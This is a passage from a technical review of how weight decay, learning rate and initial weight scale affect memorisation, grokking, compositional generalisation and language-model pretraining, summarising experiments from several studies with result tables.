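The reasoning comes from a model with two weights, u and v, whose output is their product. Suppose the correct output is 1 and training starts from u = 1 and v = 6. Gradient flow keeps D = u² − v² constant, here at −35, so training ends with squared weights that sum to about 35, although the smallest sum that gives the correct output is 2.

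Each clock corresponds to a way of breaking this conservation law. An L2 penalty shrinks D as e^(−2λt). An ordinary gradient step of size η multiplies D by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. With small batches of size B, g keeps fluctuating with a variance proportional to 1/B, so forgetting accumulates in proportion to η²/B. Adam rescales the two gradients by different amounts, so D can change in proportion to η instead of η².

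We can compute the penalty's clock for the run with η = 0.01, λ = 0.01 and batch size 128. Each pass takes 313 steps, so 300 passes take 93,900. The cosine schedule lowers the average learning rate to about 0.00505, which gives Σ ηₖ ≈ 474 and λ Σ ηₖ ≈ 4.7. In linear regression, a leftover would shrink to e^(−4.7), or 0.9% of its initial size. The table repeats this for other runs of plain SGD with a penalty, most of which used a single seed. (Das and colleagues ignore the schedule in their own estimates, so their values are about twice as large.)

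| Starting learning rate | Batch size | λ | λ Σ ηₖ | Memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 17.4 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 0.005 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.005 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

The second and third runs use different combinations of η and λ but have the same clock value and nearly the same memory. The agreement is rougher elsewhere, but most of the forgetting happens as the clock goes from about 0.5 to 2.5.

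The batch-noise clock is less reliable. At batch size 16, the run of 5,000 passes raised it from about 0.02 to 0.8, yet the memory barely changed. A likely reason is that the formula treats the noise as constant, while in a real network the gradients shrink once the network fits every example. In the two-weight model, all perfect fits have the same product of weights and make the same prediction, so the model explains how the length of the weights can depend on the start, but not why test accuracy should. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise the experiments, not as a theorem about these networks.

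### A large start acts like a low learning rate

Batch normalisation may be a simpler explanation for much of the trained network's dependence on its initialisation. In a fully normalised network trained by plain SGD without a penalty, test accuracy should depend on η and α only through η/α², which sets the effective learning rate. The table lists some of the unpenalised runs at batch size 128 in order of η/α².

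| η | α | η/α² | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.00016 | 58.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 67.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.0016 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 67.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.016 | 77.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 82.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.0% |

The last two runs differ a hundredfold in learning rate and tenfold in scale, but their accuracies are almost equal. Accuracy does not follow the effective learning rate perfectly, and at batch size 16 the pattern breaks down for η = 0.1, where the networks did not fully fit their training data. Still, the effective learning rate seems to account for most of the 26 points. Raising α from 0.1 to 2.5 lowers it 625-fold under plain SGD but only 25-fold under Adam, where the relevant ratio is η/α. This may partly explain why the initialisation affects networks trained with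 Adam so much less.

This limits the result to normalised networks, but the lasting effect of the initialisation is still real, because the slow runs fitted their training data and still generalised worse after 5,000 passes. In an unnormalised network, a large α can harm generalisation in a different way, by putting training in the lazy regime.

### Why the usual recipe hides the start

Das and colleagues chose the learning rate of 0.001 to make the network's memory of its initialisation visible. They also tested a standard recipe for this kind of network: a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, λ = 0.0005, data augmentation and 200 passes through the training data. At batch size 128, test accuracy was 94.2% at both α = 0.1 and α = 2.5, the only two scales they tried.

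Counting momentum, the steps in this recipe are about a thousand times larger than in the main grid. The penalty's clock reaches about 16, far beyond the point where the effect of the start disappeared in the earlier runs. The same calculation for Liu and colleagues' experiments gives about 3 with the penalty alone, when the bad start still lowered accuracy by four points. With the full recipe it gives about 31, and the bad start no longer lowered accuracy.

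The start can therefore make the difference between 59% and 85% test accuracy, yet have no visible effect under a training recipe that people use in practice. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They removed the penalty but kept a random start, momentum and an initial learning rate of 0.1 for their small Inception network, so the penalty made little difference.

It is harder to say which part of the recipe is responsible for the smaller gap. The penalty, the longer steps and the augmentation each reduce the gap in some experiments, and they also improve accuracy from a good start. With augmentation alone, Das and colleagues still measured a memory of 18.9 points at batch size 128, partly because the networks with large starts no longer fitted their training data. Long steps can also destabilise training. At batch size 16, the standard recipe nearly diverged for some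 seeds in the first pass, and the mean accuracy from the small start was only 86.5%.

The evidence on scale also comes from one data set and one family of architectures, and nearly all the networks used batch normalisation. With layer normalisation and augmentation, plain SGD still had a memory of 15.2 points at batch size 128. Das and colleagues did not test networks without normalisation, different scales for different layers, or μP. They name ImageNet, vision transformers and language models as the most pressing cases to test next.

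## Experiments on algorithmic tasks: memorising the examples or learning the rule

Arithmetic, unlike photographs, has an exact rule to compare a trained network with. If a network trains on part of an addition table and then fills in the rest correctly, it must have learned something about addition, because memorising the training entries would not supply the missing ones.

### Learning a table from some of its entries

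Most of the experiments use addition modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2, but with 97 numbers instead of 12. The full addition table has 9,409 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered grokking on tables like this one and described it in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, a small transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted those entries within about 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the others right. The delay is often much shorter. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a fifth of the addition table with AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. It memorised those entries within about 500 steps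 and reached 99% accuracy on the rest after 14,360 steps on average.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and found that it uses a trigonometric method. The network turns each number into an angle that is a multiple of 2π/113, then adds the angles with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the sum is automatically reduced modulo 113. Fixed features are poorly suited to this task. Pracher and colleagues cite a result by Mohamadi and colleagues that a network in the early kernel regime, where features stay nearly fixed, needs many more entries of the addition table than a network that learns features.

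In *Omnigrok* (2023), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark linked the delay to the size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, text and molecules by starting from unusually large weights, and nearly removed it on algorithmic tasks by keeping the weight norm smaller throughout training. In their explanation, a network can fit its training data at almost any large norm but generalises only within a narrower range, and weight decay takes a long time to shrink large weights into that range. Kumar and colleagues could induce or remove grokking by changing a setting that controls how lazy training is.

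### The error that weight decay leaves behind

These experiments show that the scale of the initial weights and the penalty affect the delay, but not why a network keeps changing its features once it classifies every training example correctly. Pracher and colleagues propose that the penalty causes these changes by preventing a perfect fit.

They consider a D-homogeneous network trained on the squared loss with an L2 penalty. Shrinking every weight at the rate λ shrinks every output at the rate Dλ. Take one pattern in the correct answers, such as a wave that repeats around the clock face, with size y in the answers and f in the outputs. Let h be the rate at which the tangent kernel corrects errors in this pattern. The output settles where correction and shrinkage balance:

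h(y − f) = Dλf, so the missing fraction is (y − f)/y = Dλ/(h + Dλ)

For D = 2 and λ = 0.001, a pattern with h = 0.1 is 2% too small, but one with h = 0.002 is 50% too small. The largest relative errors therefore remain in the patterns that the current features represent worst. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because the correct output only has to be larger than the others.

The remaining error continues to change the weights. If correcting an error in a pattern also strengthens the kernel along that pattern, as happens in a diagonal network with a small start, then for a network with one hidden layer approximately

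dh/dt = 2λ(q/(h + 2λ) − h)

Here q combines the size of the pattern in the answers with how strongly correcting it strengthens the kernel. A pattern absent from the answers has q = 0, and its h decays to zero. For other patterns, h approaches √(λ² + q) − λ. The factor 2λ multiplies both the growth and the decay, because the error driving the growth is proportional to λ when λ is small. A weak penalty therefore makes the features change slowly, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

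Too much weight decay prevents the network from generalising. Suppose q = 0.01 and the network generalises once h reaches 0.05. With λ = 0.001, h approaches 0.099 and so passes the threshold. With λ = 0.1, h approaches only 0.041, so the network never generalises, however long it trains. In this example, the network generalises only if λ is below 0.075.

The balance equation is a theorem for a fixed kernel. The growth equation is a rougher approximation because it describes only one pattern. It also relies on the unproven assumption that correcting that pattern strengthens the kernel along it.

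### Mapping the learning rate and weight decay

To test these predictions, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 values of λ. Every network started from the same weights and trained for 24,000 steps on 368 of the 529 possible input pairs. The runs had four kinds of outcome, and the table gives an example of each.

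| Outcome | η | λ | ηλ × steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 0.7 | Only the training entries were right |
| Grokking | 2.36 | 0.00012 | 6.7 | 90% of held-out entries were right by step 8,300 |
| Forgetting | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 43 | Training accuracy rose to 95%, then fell to 20% |
| No fitting | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 131 | Training accuracy never reached 90% |

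At weak decay, the border between memorising and grokking lies near ηλ = 0.00011, so ηλ times the number of steps must reach about 2.6 for a network to generalise. This value is close to the range in which an L2 penalty removed the effect of the starting scale in image networks. Among the runs that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted.

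Networks can also fail when the weight decay λ or the learning rate is too high. According to the fitted theory, the useful patterns cannot become strong enough above λ ≈ 0.0007. At about 0.0008, the networks no longer maintain their fit to the training data. Learning rates above roughly 19 make training unstable even when decay is weak.

Pracher and colleagues took the shapes of these borders from the theory but fitted their positions to the grid. The fit is weak evidence of how much the features change. In the fitted curve, h grows by only 0.03% between the end of memorisation and the start of generalisation, and they do not treat this as a measurement of the real growth. Each cell of the grid also contains only one run.

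A second grid of 1,890 small transformers gave a similar map, although transformers are not homogeneous. They typically reached 80% held-out accuracy when ηλ × steps was about 0.9.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found the same order of outcomes with AdamW on addition modulo 97. With λ below about 0.016, hardly any network generalised in the time allowed. As λ rose from 0.1 to 2, the time to generalise fell from 1,090 to 83 passes through the data, a 13-fold reduction for a 20-fold increase in λ. At λ = 10 the networks collapsed. In long training runs of 20,000 passes, 4 of 20 networks did not keep their accuracy on held-out entries.

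### Evidence that the features change

Since linear regression on fixed features has the same 1/(ηλ) delay, Pracher and colleagues also looked at the features directly.

They trained one network on addition modulo 97 and, for each pair of sums, averaged its tangent kernel over all pairs of examples with those sums. The result is a 97 × 97 matrix that records how strongly training on one sum affects the outputs for another. Its periodic stripes became clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. The main patterns in the matrix turned into waves, as expected from the trigonometric method.

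They also changed the features early in training to see the later effect. In each of 40 pairs of networks with the same starting weights and data, one network received an extra penalty for the first 3,000 steps that pulled its 97 × 97 matrix towards that of an already trained network. After that, both networks had the same objective. The altered networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, and the others after 20,200.

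This is stronger evidence than the timing, because the difference lasted after its cause was gone. But the target matrix came from a network trained on the same task, so the penalty also gave the altered networks information about the rule. The experiment shows that networks generalise sooner when they have better features early on, but it doesn't show whether the remaining error normally produces those features.

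### Whether the weight norm is the direct cause

If generalisation only required the weight norm to reach a suitable range, two networks with the same norm throughout training should generalise at about the same time. Truong and colleagues tested this by disturbing the network's representation, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer. At every step they replaced each example's representation with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another example's. They meant to stop the representation from concentrating in fewer directions, as it does in ordinary runs before the network generalises.

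| Condition | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with the norm matched to ordinary training | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

In the last condition, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights during training so that their norm followed the path it took in the ordinary runs. These networks still needed over 8,000 more steps, so the norm alone does not determine when a network generalises. In the ordinary runs, the norm accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the remaining time to generalisation, while a measure of how concentrated the representation was accounted for 51%.

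Truong and colleagues conclude that this concentration is the main driver. The control does not establish that, because the mixing stayed on and may slow learning in other ways, such as by blurring the information about which numbers the network is adding. The representation also became concentrated in their fully connected networks, but those networks did not generalise at all.

The result is compatible with the constrained-norm experiments of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark if a suitable norm helps but is not enough. Weight decay also stayed at λ = 1 in all three conditions, so the comparison cannot tell us whether the penalty is necessary. (Other experiments and theorems have already shown that grokking can occur without one.)

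### Combining operations in new ways

An addition table uses only one operation. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can combine several operations in ways absent from its training data. The four operations were +5, +1, −2 and −8. Each input contains a number followed by two operation symbols, along with other, irrelevant numbers. For the number 23 followed by +5 and +1, the answer is 29.

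The four operations form 16 possible ordered pairs. The training set contains 14 of them, and the test uses the other two: −2 then −8, and −8 then −2. The correct answer for both is the input number minus 10. A network that has learned the four operations separately can work this out, but one that has stored a separate rule for each training pair has no rule for either test pair.

The outcome depended on the size of the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues gave the weights in a layer with d inputs a standard deviation of d^(−g), so a larger g means smaller weights. This equals α/√d, the form used in the image experiments of Das and colleagues, when α = d^(½−g). The table shows typical settings for the three phases at λ = 0.01, converted to α for a layer with 64 inputs.

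| g | α for d = 64 | New inputs, trained pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Good | Poor |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | Good | Good |

Performance on trained pairs counted as poor when accuracy was below 90%, and part of the analysis used a 50% threshold for held-out pairs. Stronger weight decay also moved networks towards the third phase.

To see how the networks reached their answers, Zhang and colleagues blocked the information about the second operation. Inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 with +5 and 30 with −2, which both give 28, then had similar outputs in the third phase but not in the second. The third-phase networks apparently compute the two steps in order. Their weights also condense into a few directions, as in wide networks with small initial weights.

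*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which networks could give either of two plausible answers. The training data contained a deliberately wrong rule for −2 then −8, which was to subtract 6, and left out only −8 then −2. On that held-out pair, a network that combines the operations would subtract 10, while one that ignores their order and copies the wrong rule would subtract 6. Networks with small starting weights tended to subtract 10, and those with larger ones tended to subtract 6. With the largest starting weights, deep networks failed even on the pairs they had trained on.

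Both answers fit the training data, so the preference came from the training procedure. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to how much the network has to store. It needs four operations if it combines them, but ten rules if it learns one for each unordered pair. For each answer, they reported the best accuracy among nine learning rates, which may make both preferences look clearer than they are in a typical run.

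A higher learning rate, within limits, also favoured combining the operations. These transformers use layer normalisation, which makes smaller weights change direction faster at the same learning rate. Part of the effect of a small initialisation may therefore come from a higher effective learning rate.

If networks with small initial weights learn a shared rule, exceptions to that rule should slow their training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the answers for more and more pairs to ones that broke the rule. Networks with small initial weights took longer to fit the changed data, while those with large initial weights took about as long as before.

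### Tests on more realistic data

Small initial weights paired with strong weight decay also helped on several other tasks. In COGS, a network converts sentences into a formal description of their meaning. With 20,000 training examples, accuracy on familiar kinds of combination was over 99% whatever the settings, but Zhang and colleagues found that this pairing had a clear advantage on new kinds. It also did better on SCAN, where a network turns commands into sequences of actions, when "turn left" appeared in training only by itself.

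In one experiment, networks learned ordinary addition of numbers up to 999 from examples that excluded every sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. Networks with small starting weights or strong weight decay generally did well on the excluded sums, while those with large starting weights or weak decay made errors. In another experiment, an image generator trained on four of the eight combinations of size, colour and shape produced a triangle when asked for a small red circle. This happened when its weights started at the usual scale, and smaller starting weights fixed it. GPT-2 Medium language models trained on 40 billion tokens of code, or of code and Wikipedia, also predicted text better when their starting weights were smaller.

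The SCAN and COGS comparisons changed the initialisation scale and the weight decay together, so they cannot show the effect of either one alone. The image generator experiment isolates the effect of initialisation better, though on a very simple task.

### When moderate starting weights work better

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) found a different optimum on a related task. The network has to apply two operations in a row, each drawn from a set of eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols. The training set contains 45 of the 64 ordered pairs. The main experiments used two-layer transformers of width 64 and only 720 training examples.

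Without weight decay, held-out accuracy stayed between 13% and 17% at every starting scale α (guessing would give about 6%). The best setting in the grid, α = 0.8 with weight decay λ = 0.001, reached 90%, and scales from 0.8 to 1.1 worked best overall. In a test with 12 random starts per scale and weight decay during part of training, all 12 networks at α = 1.1 exceeded 50% accuracy, with a mean of 97%. At α = 0.5, only 8 of the 12 networks exceeded 50%, and the mean was 64%.

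As on modular addition, an intermediate amount of decay worked best, and too little and too much failed in different ways. At α = 0.8, mean held-out accuracy over eight random starts was 14% for λ = 0, 68% for 0.0003, 93% for 0.001, 28% for 0.003 and 11% for 0.01.

Ali then varied when the decay was active. The total decay, λ times the number of steps, was the same in every run with decay. Each value below is a mean over three runs at α = 0.8.

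| Steps with weight decay | λ | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0–5,000 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 15,000–20,000 | 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0–20,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 |

The difference between 0.93 and 0.91 is well within the variation between runs, but the failure of early decay is far too large to be explained by that variation. In a repeat of the comparison, constant decay scored 0.77, against 0.94 for decay in the middle quarter. The gap was wider with four layers, where constant decay scored 0.15 and decay in the middle scored about 0.50.

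For a simplified linear model, Ali derives that memorising proceeds at a rate independent of α, while learning to combine operations proceeds at a rate proportional to α². Early decay slows the learning of combinations, and memorisation then continues without interference. Decay after memorisation weakens the stored answers and raises the training error again, which learning the shared rule can then remove. The α² rate would explain why small initialisations are less reliable in a limited number of steps, since halving α makes learning to combine operations four times slower. But the theory also predicts that late decay has no effect, whereas decay in the last quarter reached 0.74.

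Ali's statement that decay during the first quarter of training does nothing is too strong. Decay from step 0 to step 5,000 did not help, but decay from step 400 to step 5,400 gave an accuracy of 0.93, although the two windows share 4,600 of their 5,000 steps. Because both ends of the window moved, there are two possible explanations. Either strong decay in the first few hundred steps does lasting harm, or the decay just after step 5,000 is essential. A run with decay from step 400 to step 5,000 would help to tell these apart.

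The amount of decay is also puzzling, because under Ali's printed update rule, with η = 0.003, decay shrinks the weights by only 6% over one window. On modular addition, the networks of Pracher and colleagues needed ηλ × steps of about 1 or more, compared with 0.06 in Ali's case. If Ali's code omitted the factor η, the total would be 20, which fits the strong effects better.

On addition modulo 67, Ali found no advantage in limiting the decay to part of training. The network generalised after about 700 steps with constant decay, and after about 3,500 when decay was applied only between 10% and 60% of training, partly because the decay started later. On SCAN, where "jump" was the command that appeared only by itself in training, no schedule produced a single completely correct sequence, so timing could not affect the result. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' success on SCAN, because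 they held out combinations of a different command, "turn left".

### Comparing the starting scales

The recommendations of Zhang and colleagues and of Ali are hard to compare as printed, because Zhang's 0.8 is an exponent and Ali's is a multiplier, α. For a layer with 64 inputs, Zhang's 0.8 corresponds to α ≈ 0.29, and for wider layers α is smaller. Ali's experiments with 12 random starts went no lower than α = 0.5. The results disagree most clearly near α = 1, where Zhang's networks learn the trained pairs but fail on the held-out ones, while Ali's do well on both.

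Differences between the tasks and the training runs could explain the different results. Zhang's operations all shift numbers along a line, so a network can reuse the order of the numbers, whereas Ali's random rearrangements have no such structure. Zhang's training set has 900,000 examples, and a run lasts about 92,000 steps, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for Ali's. If small initialisation mainly slows the learning of the shared rule, Zhang's longer runs would have given the network time to learn it. Some of Ali's networks reached 99% from α = 0.5, which suggests that small initialisation makes the solution harder to reach in the available time but does not rule it out. Training Ali's networks for 100,000 steps at α = 0.3 would directly test whether more time is enough.

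## Language-model training runs: single-pass data, repeated data and fine-tuning

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 3.43, for example, corresponds to a typical p of about 3%. Developers pretrain a model on a large body of general text, usually in a single pass, and then fine-tune it on smaller data sets for particular uses.

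### A single pass over fresh text

In the image experiments, each training example was repeated many times, so the network could memorise it. In a single pass, every batch contains new text. The loss on a batch, measured just before the update, therefore estimates the test loss, and the batch gradient estimates the gradient of the risk, so a penalty has very little overfitting to prevent. Chinchilla scaling, a widely used rule, also recommends about 20 tokens per weight. A model with so many more tokens than weights cannot fit them all, so there are no perfect fits to choose between.

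A small gap between training and validation loss can still appear, because the finished model has trained on the training text but not on the validation text. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measured this gap in models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight. The gap shrank steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1, but the validation loss was lowest at λ = 0.6.

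### The default of 0.1 and rules for changing it

Han and colleagues describe λ = 0.1 as a kind of default among pretraining runs with published settings, including GPT-3, Llama and OLMo 2. The scale of the starting weights usually depends on the width. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) make the variance of these weights inversely proportional to the width, so the standard deviation halves when the width grows from 512 to 2,048. The standard deviation therefore has the form α/√m used in the image experiments, with α constant.

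A value of λ means little without the learning rate and the length of the run. A run over D tokens with batches of B tokens has D/B steps, so AdamW's averaging timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, as a fraction of the run, is

τ = B/(ηλD)

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) find in *Power Lines* that the best τ follows a power law in the number of tokens per weight. The best λ can then be calculated from that τ as λ = B/(ηDτ). For a fixed model and data set, the best λ is therefore proportional to the batch size B, because larger batches mean fewer steps. In the 1.5-billion-weight runs of Han and colleagues, B is about 2.1 million tokens, D is 30 billion tokens and η peaks at 0.0004. The default λ = 0.1 gives τ ≈ 1.7, which is longer than the whole run, whereas λ = 0.6 gives τ ≈ 0.3.

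*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a similar rule, with λ inversely proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. For wider models, *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) increases λ with the square root of the width to keep the strength of each layer's output steady, while Wang and Aitchison increased it in proportion to the width. The square-root rule also appears in a model trained on purely random synthetic data, which contain nothing to generalise, so the rule must come from how the optimiser and the architecture interact.

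No single rule for adjusting learning rates and weight decays to the batch size has worked best in every setting. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compared 216 rules on a language-modelling task. Under each rule, every learning rate and weight decay either stayed fixed or scaled with the batch size or its square root. The best rule differed between language modelling and an image task, and between batch sizes within each task.

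### Repeating 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how to pretrain when text is scarce but computing power is not. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on the same 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model had seven weights per token, 140 times as many as under Chinchilla scaling.

With λ fixed at 0.1, more passes over the text first lowered the validation loss and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. Even with the learning rate and the number of passes tuned for each size, the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million. The best validation loss was about 3.75.

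They then tuned λ as well. They changed one setting at a time, by a factor of two or about three, until no single change improved the model. The table's last column is the product of the two settings before it.

| Weights | Passes | λ | Peak learning rate η | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
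| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. For N billion weights it was close to 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, which suggests that even an infinitely large model would not get below about 3.43. The tuned 1.4-billion-weight model did as well as the λ = 0.1 recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. When Kim and colleagues kept λ at 0.8, the best value for the smallest model, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. As they note, the pattern resembles isotropic linear regression, where the best penalty removes the double-descent peak.

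Another of their experiments suggests that the large λ compensates for scarce text. They used a trained 300-million-weight model to generate new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The fresh model's best λ was only 0.1, and it reached a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on real text alone.

### The random start and the order of the data

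Two runs with the same settings can differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their data. Kim and colleagues varied both, only the starting weights, or only the data order, training five 300-million-parameter models in each case. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied between runs, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. All three are far smaller than the effect of λ.

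Models with nearly equal losses can still make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues used this by averaging the models' outputs before turning them into probabilities. Three 300-million-weight models averaged this way reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of this benefit, and changing the order helped slightly more. The random start therefore affects which function the network learns even when it hardly affects the loss. These runs changed the random draw of the starting weights but not their scale, so they do not measure initialisation memory.

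The best penalty also depends on whether the models will be averaged. For large groups, half the λ that was best for a single model and twice as many passes worked best in nearly every setting. Each model then overfits more, but averaging removes part of the resulting error.

### The follow-up: autoregressive and diffusion models

The models so far are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Earlier studies found that diffusion models did better than autoregressive ones on repeated text, but they used a weight decay of λ = 0.1 for both. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with weak and strong weight decay. The strong values were 0.8 for the smallest model in the table and 1.6 for the other two.

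| Validation loss | 140 million weights | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, λ = 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, λ = 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

Strong weight decay removed the diffusion models' advantage. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the comparison does not show that autoregressive models are now better. The diffusion rows give cleaner evidence about λ because only λ changed between them, whereas in the autoregressive runs Xu and colleagues also raised the learning rate at least fivefold and retuned the number of passes.

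Hiding some tokens during training still helped when weight decay was already strong. Xu and colleagues added a second prediction loss on partly masked text to autoregressive training, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-weight model from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five runs. For a 72-million-weight model, the gain was only 0.006. Weight decay therefore leaves some overfitting that a penalty or a change to the training task can prevent.

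They also tuned λ separately for each model size and amount of text.

| Weights | Learning rate | Best λ, 100 million tokens | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 140 million | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 257 million | 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 0.001 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Doubling the amount of text usually halved the best λ. For the smallest model with the most text, the best λ was the default, although Xu and colleagues write that the best λ was consistently much larger than the default.

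The best weight decay λ is eight times as large for the largest models in the table as for the smallest, mostly to compensate for a best learning rate η that is ten times lower. With batches of about 262,000 tokens, the averaging timescale 1/(ηλ) is between 0.7 and 1.6 passes over the text for every entry, which agrees with the nearly constant timescale that Wang and Aitchison found.

### The best λ for pretraining is often not the best after fine-tuning

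A developer who plans to fine-tune a model cares how well it performs afterwards. Han and colleagues pretrained models with different values of λ, each in a single pass, and then fine-tuned them all in the same way on six sets of reasoning problems. The table shows the best value of λ they tried.

| Model | Tokens per weight | Values tried | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
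| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 11 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two optima differ in four of the five cases. The 4-billion-weight model is weak evidence either way, because the only values tried were 0, 0.1 and 1.0. At 140 tokens per weight, the pretraining loss was 2.609 for λ = 0.1, 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0, yet the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the one trained with 0.1.

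The optimal λ is lower at 140 tokens per weight than at 20, by about as much as the averaging timescale predicts. The longer run has seven times as many steps, so keeping λ times the number of steps constant would move the best value for pretraining loss from 0.6 to 0.09, and the best value after fine-tuning from 1.0 to 0.14. The nearest non-zero grid value to both predictions was 0.1, so only the optimum of 0.3 after fine-tuning is higher than expected.

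Stronger weight decay in pretraining still gave better results after fine-tuning when Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with three pretraining learning rates, and then with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size during fine-tuning. But it can lower performance before fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per weight, the model with λ = 1.0 averaged 56% on five general benchmarks, against 61% for λ = 0.1.

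The reason strong decay helps is less certain. A linear classifier predicted a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the internal representations of models trained with stronger decay. In these models, the product of the query and key matrices, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others, also had a lower rank, as expected from matrix factorisation. The rank was nearly full at the default λ and roughly halved at λ = 1.0. Han and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They changed only λ, so they can attribute the better fine-tuning results to λ but not to either property.

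### Optimisation, regularisation and scale

Raising λ limits the size of the weights, but it also raises the effective learning rate of normalised layers and shortens the averaging timescale. In the repeated-text runs, it also removes what remains of the random initialisation. For the tuned 300-million-weight model of Kim and colleagues, λ times the sum of the learning rates is about 31, so practically nothing of the starting weights remains directly in the final ones. In their best run of the same size with λ = 0.1, the product is about 0.3, and 73% remains. The tuned model is better, but the sweep cannot separate the effects of its smaller weights, its different effective steps and the loss of its starting weights.

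For single-pass training, D'Angelo and colleagues separated two of these effects by matching the effective learning rate without weight decay, which reproduced the benefit of decay. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report the same test on repeated text. If the matched run still overfitted there, weight decay would have an effect beyond changing the effective learning rate.

The effect of model size is also hard to isolate, because the larger models used lower learning rates and differently shaped networks. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-weight model had 16 layers, while their 600-million-weight model had 24. They suspect that the difference in depth made the larger model worse at λ = 0.1. The repeated-text experiments stop at 1.4 billion weights and 1.6 billion distinct tokens, far below the largest training runs. None of the sweeps varied the initialisation scale at a fixed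 λ, so they cannot show whether strong decay makes that scale irrelevant in language models.

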